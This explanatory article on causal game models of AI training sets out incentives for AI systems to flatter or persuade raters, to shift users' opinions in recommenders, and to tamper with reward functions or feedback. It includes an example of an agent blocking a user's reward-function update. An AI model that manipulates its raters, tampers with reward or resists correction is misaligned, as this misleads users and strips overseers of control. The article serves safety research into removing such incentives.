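# Causal Game Models of AI Training, Oversight and Manipulation

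## Causal diagrams and games with an AI system as a player

Causal game models are mathematical models of an AI system together with the people who train, rate or oversee it. They combine causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, with game theory, which studies how players make choices based on payoffs. AI safety researchers use them to work out whether a system would score better on its training objective by influencing the people who judge its work, and whether a different objective would remove that advantage. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a version with a single decision-maker, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to several.

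A small example introduces the parts. A user shows an AI assistant a flawed plan. The assistant can point out the flaw (a candid answer) or praise the plan (a flattering one). The user rates the answer from one to five stars, and training shifts the assistant towards answers that earn more stars. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

### One rated answer as a causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables, a function for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes, and chance terms, which stand for everything the modeller leaves out. The chance terms are independent of one another, and no chain of arrows may lead from a variable back to itself. For the assistant and its user:

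- *Tone* (T): the user writes eagerly with probability 0.6 and guardedly with probability 0.4.
- *Answer* (A): candid or flattering. For now, suppose that the assistant flatters eager users and is candid with guarded ones.
- *Opinion* (O): 1 if the user comes away with an inflated opinion of the plan, otherwise 0. Only an eager user who receives flattery ends up at 1.
- *Rating* (R): 1 + C + 2O + G stars. C is 1 for a candid answer and 0 for a flattering one. G is a chance term, 0 or 1 with equal probability, for how generous the user happens to be.

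Candour therefore adds one star for being useful, and an inflated opinion adds two. The layout follows an example from Everitt and colleagues in which a recommender system's posts affect a user's opinions, and posts and opinions together determine clicks. Under this rule, eager users give the flattering answers they receive 3.5 stars on average, guarded users give their candid answers 2.5, and the overall average is 3.1.

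An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function alone, so only variables downstream of X can change. Setting X to x differs from observing that X = x. In the assistant's logs, flattering answers average 3.5 stars. If a developer acted on this and made the assistant flatter everyone, do(A = flattering), the average would be only 2.7, because guarded users rate flattery 1.5 and none of them received it in the logs. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) shows the same difference in a military deterrence game. In one equilibrium, a state that has issued an explicit threat has an expected payoff of 1, but a state forced by its allies to issue one has an expected payoff of 0, because only strong states threaten voluntarily.

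A counterfactual concerns one particular conversation. Suppose a log shows that a user gave a flattering answer four stars, and we want to know what rating the same user would have given a candid answer. First, infer the chance terms. Flattery gets four stars only if the user was eager and generous, so G = 1. Second, apply the intervention do(A = candid). Third, recompute everything downstream. The opinion stays sober and the rating is 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3. With no evidence about the user, the same intervention gives a predicted rating of 2.5. The counterfactual rating is half a star higher because the log shows that this user is generous.

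In a nested counterfactual, one variable is set to the value it would have had in a hypothetical case. For example, we can ask what rating an eager user would give a flattering answer if their opinion were what it would have been after a candid one. Everitt and colleagues write such quantities with stacked subscripts, in this case R with subscript O, where O has the subscript "candid". Changing only the opinion lowers the average rating from 3.5 to 1.5, so flattery gains two stars through its effect on the user's opinion. It also loses one star because the answer is less useful, which leaves a net advantage of one star over a candid answer (3.5 against 2.5).

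No actual user reads a flattering answer but holds the opinion of someone who read a candid one, so ratings data alone would not reveal this quantity. It has a definite value only because the model supplies the functions. Vonk and colleagues leave counterfactuals out of their guide for practitioners on the grounds that the practical usefulness of counterfactuals is still under scrutiny. That is a fair worry for anyone estimating these numbers from data, but it has less force when the aim is to reason about a design whose functions the designer partly writes.

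### The assistant as a decision-maker

So far the assistant has followed a rule that the modeller wrote down. A causal influence diagram leaves that rule unspecified. It sorts the variables into chance nodes, decision nodes and utility nodes, usually drawn as circles, squares and diamonds. In the running case, the answer becomes a decision node and the rating a utility node. An arrow into a decision node marks what the decision-maker observes before choosing. The diagram has an arrow from tone to the answer because the assistant sees how the user writes, but none from G to the answer because it cannot see who is generous.

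A policy is a rule that fills the blank, by assigning an answer (or odds over answers) to each thing the assistant might observe. Once a policy is in place the diagram is an ordinary structural causal model again, and interventions and counterfactuals have their usual meaning. With two tones and two answers there are four policies without randomness:

| Policy | Average stars |
|---|---|
| Always candid | 2.5 |
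| Always flattering | 2.7 |
| Flatter eager users only | 3.1 |
| Flatter guarded users only | 2.1 |

Decision analysts devised influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine-learning system will do, on the idealisation that training finds a policy with the highest expected utility. The diagram then has to match the problem that the learning algorithm solves. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) explicitly uses its diagrams to represent the causal structure that an algorithm optimises, which may differ from the structure that generates the data. For instance, if a training method scores each answer in isolation, its diagram has no arrow from today's flattery to next week's ratings, even if flattered users do come back in a better mood.

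Once a policy is fixed, the nested counterfactual can be used to test for what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. The system has this incentive on the user's opinion when every optimal policy would yield a different utility if the opinion were held at the value it would take under some other answer. For the eager user, the utility is 3.5, but it would be 1.5 with the opinion held at that other value, so the system has the incentive.

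### The user as a second player

This diagram treats the user as a fixed formula that turns answers into stars, but actual users can change how they rate. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, allow for several players by assigning each decision node and utility node to one of them. Each player chooses a policy for its own decisions, aiming to maximize the expected sum of its own utilities. These diagrams can be much smaller than game trees. In one of their examples, landowners along a new road each decide what to build after seeing the plots just before theirs. The diagram grows in proportion to the number of landowners, whereas a tree listing every course of play grows exponentially.

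The arrows in a multi-agent influence diagram need only represent statistical dependence. Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as such a diagram whose arrows are causal whatever policies the players adopt. If each variable is also a fixed function of its causes and a chance term, the model is a structural causal game and can be used to answer counterfactual questions.

We can turn the running case into a game if we keep only the eager users and let each choose between rating at first glance and checking the plan elsewhere before rating. A user who checks keeps a sober opinion regardless of the answer. The user chooses without knowing whether the praise is deserved, so no arrow runs from the answer to the user's decision. A candid answer is worth 4 to the user, unnoticed flattery 0, and flattery caught by checking 3, since the user then has to repair the plan alone. Checking subtracts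 1 from the user's payoff. In each cell, the first number is the assistant's average star rating and the second is the user's payoff.

| | User rates at first glance | User checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 2.5, 4 | 2.5, 3 |
| Flattering answer | 3.5, 0 | 1.5, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In this game, no pair of constant choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, the assistant flatters one time in three and the user checks one time in two. At those rates, candour and flattery both earn the assistant 2.5 stars, and the user gets about 2.67 with or without checking.

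Randomised policies like these complicate counterfactuals. A policy of flattering one time in three sets the probability of flattery but not which random draws produce it, and the answer to a counterfactual question about a single conversation can depend on which draws do. Hammond and colleagues propose treating a player's draws as independent across policies and across situations, a modelling choice that no rating log could confirm.

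### Mechanism nodes

The diagram of this game has no arrow between the two decisions, because neither player sees the other's move. But the players' policies still depend on each other. Candour earns more stars than flattery if users check more than half the time, and fewer if they check less. Hammond and colleagues show this dependence by adding a mechanism node for every variable, which represents how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism node of a decision is the player's policy, and that of the rating is the formula that converts answers and opinions into stars.

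Arrows between mechanism nodes show what a player's choice of policy responds to. One arrow runs from the user's policy to the assistant's, and another runs back because a user has more reason to check an assistant that flatters often. Mechanism nodes may form such a loop, unlike ordinary nodes. A third arrow runs from the rating formula to the assistant's policy. No arrow runs from the user's own payoffs to the assistant's policy, because what users care about affects the assistant only through how they rate.

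Koller and Milch described a forerunner of these arrows called strategic relevance, which holds when a player must know the rule behind another decision to choose well. In their example, Alice considers poisoning a tree that blocks her view, and her neighbour Bob can call a tree doctor if he sees it sicken. Alice needs to know how Bob responds to a sick tree, but Bob does not need to know Alice's policy because he can see the tree's condition. Similarly, a user who could immediately tell flattery from candour could choose well without knowing how often the assistant flatters.

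Mechanism nodes also separate two interventions that look alike. Suppose a company makes every user check before rating. If the change comes after training has finished, the assistant still flatters one time in three. Its rating drops to about 2.17 stars, and the user's payoff stays at about 2.67. Hammond and colleagues call this a post-policy intervention, which acts on the decision node. If training takes the change into account, the assistant becomes candid throughout and the user's payoff rises to 3. This is a pre-policy intervention, which acts on the mechanism node. In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) raise a matching question about an AI helper that assists in judging another system. They ask how the learner will behave if the helper always approves, and whether the learner knows that it does.

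A well-meant rule can also fail when the firms it governs adapt to it. Hammond and colleagues tested a proposal by a British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, to stop home insurers charging existing customers more than new ones. The regulator expected renewing customers to pay less. But in a model with two firms and real market figures, the renewal price rose from £244 to £250 at one firm and £288 at the other, because 28% of customers never switch and the firms did better by charging them more. Hammond and colleagues stress that the model is very simple, and it does not forecast the insurance market. It does show that a calculation that held the firms' policies fixed would have missed the price rise.

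Some players may know of a change while others do not, as when users have read a new rating guideline that has not yet been incorporated into the training pipeline. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory so that each player may know of some interventions and not others. It also covers commitment, where a player gains by binding itself to a policy before play begins. If a user could credibly promise to check slightly more than half the time, the assistant would be candid and the user would receive a payoff of nearly 3.5, well above the equilibrium payoff.

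### What a payoff table leaves out

A safety analyst typically wants to know how a system earns its reward. They might ask whether the assistant gains stars by changing the user's opinion, and whether it would behave differently if it could not gain them that way.

The payoff table cannot settle this, because different causal stories produce the same table. In the first story, flattery inflates the user's opinion of the plan and checking prevents it. In a second story, flattery does not affect anyone's opinion of the plan. Eager users enjoy a warm tone and add two stars for it, unless they check and find the praise undeserved. If the users' payoffs are the same as before, the table and the equilibrium are unchanged, but the nested counterfactual differs. When the user rates at first glance and the opinion is held at its value under a candid answer, flattery earns 1.5 stars in the first story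 and 3.5 in the second. An objective that ignored gains made through the user's opinion would therefore make the assistant candid in the first story but would not change its behaviour in the second.

Koller and Milch (2003) argued that the two traditional formats, the payoff table and the game tree, obscure much of the structure of real games. The tree is the better of the two for causal purposes. Hammond and colleagues show that it can express some interventions and, with extra work, counterfactuals, though it has no explicit way to represent how one player's policy depends on another's. However, diagrams hide the difference between a line of play that ends immediately and one that continues for several moves, which is visible in a tree.

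### The human as environment or as player

Most published analyses of AI incentives use the single-player diagram, which treats the human as part of the environment. Hammond and colleagues observed in 2023 that work on incentives had covered only one agent making one decision. More recent extensions often start with a single agent too. For example, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) covers decisions that recur over time but leaves settings with several agents to future work.

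The two kinds of model can give different predictions. Suppose users currently check one answer in four. A single-player diagram treats that rate as fixed, so flattery earns 3 stars against 2.5 for candour, and the optimal policy is to flatter every eager user. In the game this cannot last, because a user who is always flattered gets 2 by checking and 0 otherwise, and so would start checking. Which prediction to trust depends on whether the human can respond before the policy settles. If a system trains on a fixed set of old ratings, the raters are part of the environment and the simpler diagram is the right one. That diagram is much less reliable for a product whose users learn from experience, or when an overseer revises the rules after each incident.

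The game takes more work to build than the single-player diagram, because the modeller has to state what the human wants and how well the human pursues it. The game may also have several equilibria that give different answers. The single-player diagram often needs no numbers, because Everitt and colleagues prove that the arrows alone determine which incentives are possible, though not how strong they are.

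Both kinds of model take the causal graph as given. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore classes this kind of analysis as descriptive, because it derives what the agent has an incentive to do from a given graph. Everitt and colleagues reply in part that many of the arrows follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. That is true of the arrow from the star rating to the training signal, which an engineer wrote, but the arrow from a flattering answer to an inflated opinion is a claim about human psychology and needs its own evidence.

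## When a system gains by influencing its feedback

An AI system's answer can change the mind of the person who rates it, and the rating may then reflect that change as well as the answer. The instrumental control incentive, mentioned earlier with the flattering assistant, formalizes this possibility. In a smaller example, again with invented numbers, a rater's score is the quality of an answer plus whatever the answer adds by shifting the rater's opinion. A plain answer has quality 0.7 and doesn't shift the rater's opinion. A persuasive answer has quality 0.5 but adds 0.4 by shifting it.

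| | Quality | Opinion shift | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Persuasive answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Persuasive answer, opinion held at its "plain" value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

An assistant that maximises its rating gives the persuasive answer and gets a rating of 0.9. If it gave the same answer but the rater's opinion were what a plain answer would have produced, the rating would drop to 0.5. The 0.4 difference comes from the answer's effect on the rater's opinion, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on that opinion.

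### The definition

Everitt and colleagues define the incentive for models with a single decision. Let c stand for what the system observes before it acts, U for its total utility, and X_d for the value that a variable X would take if the system chose action d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in context c if, under every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c]

The right-hand side is the expected utility of following the policy. The left-hand side is the expected utility when the system still follows the policy but X takes the value it would have had under d. The condition is that some alternative action d would change expected utility through its effect on X alone. In the example, d is the plain answer, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.9.

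The formula does not specify which alternative actions count, but an earlier version of the definition does, in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020). For each optimal policy, it is enough that one alternative action makes a difference in one context that can occur.

An introductory essay by Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggests picturing the test as a system with two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the system's utility, X carries the incentive. Here one copy would set the rater's opinion and the other would set the quality of the answer.

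The definition covers more cases than its name suggests. The incentive can be present even when the best policy is entirely honest. Suppose the persuasive answer added only 0.1 through opinion. Its rating would be 0.6, so the assistant would do better to give the plain answer, which is rated 0.7. The incentive would still apply to the opinion, because a plain answer combined with the shifted opinion would score 0.8. The definition also counts influence that lowers the rating, because it uses "≠". If a blunt answer earns a high rating despite annoying the rater, the incentive applies to the annoyance too.

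The incentive also doesn't have to explain the system's choice. Suppose the two qualities are swapped, so that the persuasive answer has 0.7 and the plain one 0.5. The persuasive answer then earns 1.1, but would earn only 0.7 if the opinion were held at its "plain" value, so the incentive is present. Yet the assistant would give the same answer even if opinions could not shift. Determining whether a system acts *in order to* change someone's opinion requires a separate definition of intent.

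The definition is narrow in one respect, because the inequality has to hold under *every* optimal policy. For example, we can keep the original numbers and add a third possible answer, a piece of software that the rater scores at 0.9 by running automatic tests, whatever the rater's opinion. The software and the persuasive answer are then both optimal. If an assistant always supplies the software, changing the rater's opinion makes no difference to the score, so by the definition there is no incentive on opinion. But training might still settle on the persuasive answer.

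### Reading the incentive off a graph

Testing the inequality requires numbers, but Everitt and colleagues prove a criterion that requires only the graph. A causal influence diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In the example, this path is answer → opinion → rating.

One half of the proof shows that there can be no incentive without such a path. If no chain of arrows leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the system does, so X_d equals X and replacing X with X_d changes nothing. If no chain leads from X to a utility node, then changing X doesn't affect the utility. In both cases the two sides of the inequality are equal for any policy and any values of the chance terms.

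The other half shows that every graph with such a path can produce the incentive. Carey and colleagues construct a model in which every variable is 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the action at its start, so the best action is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Holding X at the value it would have under action 0 makes the variables after it copy that 0, so the utility falls to 0.

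This construction gives one set of numbers that produces the incentive, but other numbers on the same graph may not, hence the word "admits" in the theorem. If raters were immune to persuasion, there would be no incentive to influence their opinion, because the answer could not change it. The incentive could also be absent if an inflated opinion raised the rating in one way and lowered it by the same amount in another. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph admits it. He suggests that a proof might follow the known result that statistical dependence is present in almost all models whose graph allows it.

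The criterion is therefore much more useful for ruling out incentives than for finding them. If the graph is correct, a missing path guarantees that the incentive is absent whatever numbers the model uses, while a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

A path can also be desirable. The answer's quality and the rater's opinion both lie on paths from the decision to the rating, and the purpose of collecting ratings is to give the system an incentive to improve quality. The criterion applies equally to both variables, so someone has to decide which variables a system should not gain by influencing, and then check whether any of them lies on a path.

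Conversations usually involve more than one answer, and when there are several decisions, the incentive at one can depend on the policy at the others. Carey gives the example of a lock that opens only when both digits are 9. If the first decision sets its digit to 9, the second has an incentive to control the other digit. If the first sets an 8, that incentive disappears because the lock stays shut either way. The analyst can still use the graph to rule out incentives by treating all decisions but one as chance variables and looking for a path from the remaining decision.

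This shortcut is less reliable with several players, because one player's policy can affect another's even when no arrow connects their decisions. The single-player criterion might therefore miss an incentive.

### Control that a system would value but does not have

The instrumental control incentive developed from an older idea in decision analysis, the value of control. A variable has positive value of control if a decision-maker could achieve higher expected utility by also choosing how that variable behaves. For example, a chess player would gain a great deal from controlling whether the opponent resigns on the next move. Usually no available move would make the opponent resign, so resignation has positive value of control but no instrumental control incentive.

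*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to AI systems and called it an "intervention incentive". Its graphical criterion requires a directed path from a variable X to a utility node, after deleting arrows into the decision from observations that cannot improve that decision. The path does not have to start at the decision, so the criterion also picks out things that the system cannot affect. The paper acknowledges this with the example of gravity, which people may wish were weaker but can do little about.

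The broader notion, value of control, is useful because a diagram may omit a route that exists in reality. Everitt and colleagues mention a demonstration in which the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game made the game run arbitrary code. A diagram of the game as its designers understood it would show no arrow from the player's moves to the program that computes the score. That program would still have value of control, meaning it would be worth controlling if a route were found.

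However, the 2019 definition is too broad for predicting what a system will do. Carey and colleagues made this criticism in 2020, using the chess example. They added the requirement that the decision can influence X and called the result a control incentive. The 2021 paper renamed it an instrumental control incentive, because controlling X is a tool for achieving utility.

Suppose a question-answering system's reward depends on whether its predictions come true. If it forecasts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and make the forecast correct. There is a causal path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the system may gain by making self-fulfilling prophecies.

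Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle, in which a coin flip determines whether people read each answer. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads it, and the system earns 1 if the answer is correct and −1 otherwise. The state of the world still affects the reward on tails, so there is still an incentive under the 2019 criterion. Under the later criterion, there is no incentive in either case, because on heads no path leads from the world to the reward, and on tails no path leads from the answer to the world.

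In graphical terms, the instrumental control incentive is a narrower condition than value of control, since any path from the decision through X to utility contains a path from X to utility. With particular numbers, however, X can have either one without the other. In the original example the opinion has both. An assistant that could set the opinion independently would do so while giving the plain answer, and would earn 1.1 instead of 0.9. In the version where the persuasive answer is also the better one, the assistant already earns 1.1. If 0.4 is the largest possible shift, the opinion has no value of control, because additional control would bring no benefit, but the incentive remains because it concerns influence the assistant already has.

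An experimenter could in principle measure value of control by setting X and observing the utility. But the newer, refined definition relies on a nested counterfactual, and Carey acknowledges the criticism that estimating such a counterfactual requires assumptions no experiment can test.

### Response incentives

The world can also influence the system's decision. Everitt and colleagues say that a system has a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on that variable would change the system's action in at least one possible situation. The assistant that flattered eager users and was candid with guarded ones had a response incentive on the user's tone. It had no instrumental control incentive on tone, because the user wrote before the assistant replied.

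The graphical criterion requires a directed path from the variable to the decision, again after deleting arrows from observations that cannot help. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In this hypothetical population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race even though the model observes only gender and high school, and it admits no response incentive on gender.

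If there is a response incentive on race, every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing an applicant's race would sometimes change the prediction. Withholding the applicant's high school from the model removes the incentive, but also removes information the university wanted for accuracy.

In other settings, designers want a response incentive. For example, they want a system to respond to an instruction to shut down, but they do not want it to gain by influencing whether the instruction arrives. In a diagram with one decision, no variable can carry both incentives, because it would have to lie both before and after the decision, and arrows may not form a loop. An instruction that arrives midway through a task comes after the system's earlier actions and before its later ones, so a model of it needs at least two decisions.

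Value of information is a broader concept related to response incentives. A variable has value of information if a decision-maker would do better if it could observe that variable. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The pilot would benefit from knowing the altitude but has no way to respond to it.

### The content recommender

The standard diagram in this literature shows a recommender, which was the model for the flattering assistant, with posts instead of answers and clicks instead of stars. The full version also includes the user's initial opinions and the system's model of them, which it uses to choose posts. Applying the criteria to each variable gives the following results.

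| Variable | Value of control | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| System's model of those opinions | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Influenced opinions | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |
| Clicks | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |

The system should respond to the user's original opinions, since that is how it finds posts the user likes. The incentive on clicks comes with the objective. Designers worry about the instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for example, that if emotional users click more predictably, a recommender could raise its click rate by showing posts that provoke strong emotions. Carey and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that such systems may change people to make them more predictable. The diagram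 shows only that nothing in the structure of the task prevents this.

Two arrows create the path, one from posts to opinions and one from opinions to clicks. People react to the posts they read, so designers can do little about the first arrow, but they can change the system's objective. In the redesign that both papers describe, the system's utility depends on predicted clicks, which a separate model computes from the user's original opinions. Influenced opinions then have no arrow leading to the utility, so the system no longer has an incentive to change the user's opinions. It still has an incentive to choose posts with many predicted clicks, so it continues to offer content that the user is likely to enjoy.

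### One interaction is enough

A system can have an incentive to influence its feedback even when training scores each answer in isolation. As Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, a person has to see an output before judging it, so the output can affect the person's state of mind before the judgement is made. Longer interactions, in which a system could shape a user over months and benefit later, strengthen the effect, but the incentive can exist in a single interaction. The plain and persuasive answers are an example, since the rater reads one answer and gives one score.

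Designers cannot remove this path simply by shielding the rater from the answer, because a rating that did not depend on the answer would teach the system nothing. For the feedback to be useful, the answer has to change at least the rater's belief about how good the answer is.

The result therefore depends heavily on how finely the diagram separates the rater's mental states. A diagram with a single node for "opinion" will always admit the incentive, however well the rating process works. A more informative diagram separates the rater's judgement of the answer from other states, such as mood and political views. Any use of human feedback brings an incentive to influence the judgement. An incentive to influence mood or political views is a sign that the rating rewards something other than the quality of the work, and a designer can try to remove it, for instance by asking raters to check specific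 facts.

### When the diagram is clean and the behaviour is not

Everitt and colleagues stress that the redesigned recommender's click predictor must estimate what the *original* user would click, excluding any effect of earlier posts on that user's opinions. The diagram does not show this condition. One way to meet it is to train the predictor on posts that users saw individually.

Otherwise, the assistant may choose persuasion even when the criterion finds no incentive on opinion. Suppose the assistant's utility is a predicted rating, computed by a model that learned from ordinary raters. Those raters gave persuasive answers 0.9 and plain ones 0.7, so the model predicts those ratings and the assistant still chooses the persuasive answer. But in the diagram, the answer now affects the predicted rating directly, not through anyone's opinion, so the criterion finds no incentive on opinion.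 If the model had learned to leave out the opinion shift, it would predict 0.5 for the persuasive answer and 0.7 for the plain one, and the assistant would answer plainly. The diagram is the same for both models, although the assistant chooses a different answer under each.

Carey and colleagues describe the general problem as one of proxies. If a system has no incentive on one variable, that makes little practical difference when an incentive on another variable leads to the same decisions. Here the predicted rating is a proxy for the rater's shifted opinion.

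Carey's thesis contains a sharper version, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In Q-learning, a system learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst treats the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, the future state of the environment lies on a path to utility and admits the incentive. If the analyst instead treats only the action-picking part as an agent, one that maximises the estimate, the effect on the future state is a side effect, even though the machine and its behaviour are the same. Representing the estimator as a second player that aims for accuracy does not help, because the same variables still meet the criterion. A designer who relies on a learned estimate of reward therefore has to examine separately what data the estimator learned from.

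## Tampering with the process that supplies reward

Raters, reward models, sensors and code determine the reward an AI system receives for its actions, and a capable system may be able to alter any of them. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has an incentive to make such alterations and which changes to the training objective remove that incentive. Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna became co-authors with a 2021 revision. The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly observes its environment, acts and receives a reward, and aims to maximize its total reward.

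The reward at time t is R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world that the task concerns and Θ_t is the implemented reward function, meaning the numbers or code that determine how much each state is worth. In a real system, Θ is stored on a computer and the agent's actions may affect it, although textbook treatments hold it constant.

Reward tampering changes the process that supplies an agent's reward, whereas reward gaming exploits a mistake in the reward function without changing that process. For example, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled through the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Removing the incentive to tamper does not correct a reward function that was wrong from the start.

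### Changing the reward function

In Everitt and Hutter's running example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a small grid. At each step it earns

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The designer sets Θ_diamond to +1 and Θ_rock to −1, so a goal area with one diamond and one rock earns 0. The grid also contains two tiles that flip these signs when the agent stands on them. After the agent visits the rock tile, the same goal area earns 2. The agent therefore gets the most reward by flipping the sign of Θ_rock and filling the goal area with both diamonds and rocks.

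In the diagram, the intended path is action → state → reward, and the tampering path is action → reward function → reward. Both paths meet the graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive, so an incentive to tamper is possible but not certain.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives conditions under which tampering is always the best choice. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action secures an observed reward of 1 from any state, and that no task action earns more than r on average, where r is below 1. Reward at each step counts γ times as much as reward at the step before. Tampering forever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Working on the task for one step and then acting optimally is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 − r less. Getting better at the task can raise r and narrow this gap, but tampering remains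 the better choice as long as r is below 1. These conditions are demanding, because the tampering action must be available in every state and work every time.

Everitt and Hutter do not expect isolation or encryption to keep the reward function secure as agents become more capable, so they change what the agent maximises.

### Judging the future by today's function

A standard agent scores a plan by R(S_k; Θ_k), using whatever reward function will be in force at the future time k. An agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation scores it by R(S_k; Θ_t), where t is the present. This replaces the arrow from each future reward function to the reward with an arrow from today's function, which the agent's next action comes too late to change. In the grid, the plan of flipping the sign and delivering a diamond and a rock now scores 0 per step, compared with 1 for the diamond alone. Jürgen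 Schmidhuber proposed this approach in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code.

The agent must be able to query the reward function about states it has only predicted. Many systems instead learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received, which does not remove the incentive to tamper. If such an agent has ever stepped on the rock tile by accident, an accurate predictor will forecast high reward for doing it again.

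Another problem is time inconsistency. Tomorrow the agent will act on tomorrow's reward function, which may differ from today's. It might carry rocks into the goal area until somebody changes the function, and then carry them out again. Everitt and Hutter model this by drawing the agent at each time step as a separate player with its own payoffs, so the agent is in a game with its later selves.

The outcome depends on whether the agent foresees the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent expects to deliver ten diamonds today, half after noon. The user plans to install a new reward function at noon, after which the agent would deliver no more diamonds. Blocking the update would take as long as delivering one diamond.

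| | Diamonds forecast if it allows the update | Diamonds forecast if it blocks the update |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that foresees its change of behaviour | 5 | 9 |
| Agent that ignores it | 10 | 9 |

The first agent, which Everitt and Hutter call "TI-aware", blocks the update. A causal path runs from its action today to tomorrow's reward function, then to tomorrow's action, and then to a state that today's function will score. The second, "TI-unaware" agent plans as if all its later actions would maximize reward under today's function. In a diagram of its beliefs, tomorrow's function has no effect on tomorrow's action, so the path is broken and the agent has no reason to interfere with the update.

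Neither version is clearly better. The foreseeing agent protects its reward function from accidents and attackers, but also from its users' corrections. The other agent accepts those corrections but doesn't guard against damage either. It will walk across the sign-flipping tiles if they lie on the shortest route. Because its current function rewards every diamond, it may also launch a diamond factory that nobody can switch off, even if it can predict that the user will want no more than a million.

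Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016) made similar distinctions earlier for agents that can modify themselves. According to the summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), agents that evaluate the future with their current utility function are safe, "hedonistic" agents that use their future utility function are dangerous, and "ignorant" agents may modify themselves out of indifference.

A designer may get either version without choosing it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that Q-learning tends to produce agents that ignore the change, because it estimates the value of each action as if the best choices will follow. SARSA, a related method that learns from the choices the agent actually makes afterward, may produce agents that foresee the change.

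### Steering the feedback

For most real tasks, nobody can write down a good reward function, so developers train a reward model on human feedback. If they keep training it while the agent acts, the agent's actions can affect the feedback, which determines the reward function. The tampering path now runs action → feedback → reward.

Everitt and Hutter add two people to the grid, an expert who reports the user's preferences correctly and a fool who approves of everything. In a simplified version, the user wants diamonds, and the expert has just said so. The fool always answers "rock". The agent has two moves left. A search for a diamond succeeds one time in four, while a rock is always available. The agent earns 1 for gathering an item that matches what the reward is based on. The table shows the total reward the agent expects from two plans.

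| Reward based on | Search for diamonds twice | Ask the fool, then take a rock |
|---|---|---|
| Latest feedback | 0.5 | 1 |
| Feedback received before the plan begins | 0.5 | 0 |
| The user's actual preference | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feedback that a safe policy would have received | 0.5 | 0 |

The first row is ordinary reward modelling, and the agent goes to the fool. The other three rows are remedies.

The second row applies current-reward-function optimisation to the reward model, and requires an agent that ignores future changes to that model. In a variant where the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it feedback, an agent that foresees these changes runs from both, because either could change what it later pursues. An agent that ignores the changes neither seeks nor avoids feedback. It therefore learns the right task only if correct feedback is more likely than incorrect feedback to reach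 it by chance, and it could inadvertently cut off the user's means of giving feedback.

In the third row, the agent maximises R(S; Θ\*), where Θ\* is the user's actual preferences. The agent never observes Θ\* and treats feedback as evidence about it. This design replaces the arrow from feedback to reward with one from Θ\*, which the agent cannot affect. The agent still has a reason to seek feedback, because better information leads to better actions. But asking the fool wastes a move, because the fool says "rock" whatever the user wants. More generally, an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule can't plan to move them in a chosen direction, because the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief.

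The drawback is that the designer must specify how probable each piece of feedback is for each possible preference and each state, including states in which the agent has tampered with the feedback. The agent can't learn these probabilities from data because it never sees Θ\*. If the designer mistakenly describes the fool as being as reliable as the expert, the agent still has no incentive to obtain one answer over another, since it expects an honest reply. But if it asks the fool, it will believe the answer and collect rocks. As with the click predictor, the diagram would not show the mistake.

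### Rigged learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general definition of what it means for an agent to control what it learns. It describes a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given the complete history of the agent's actions and observations.

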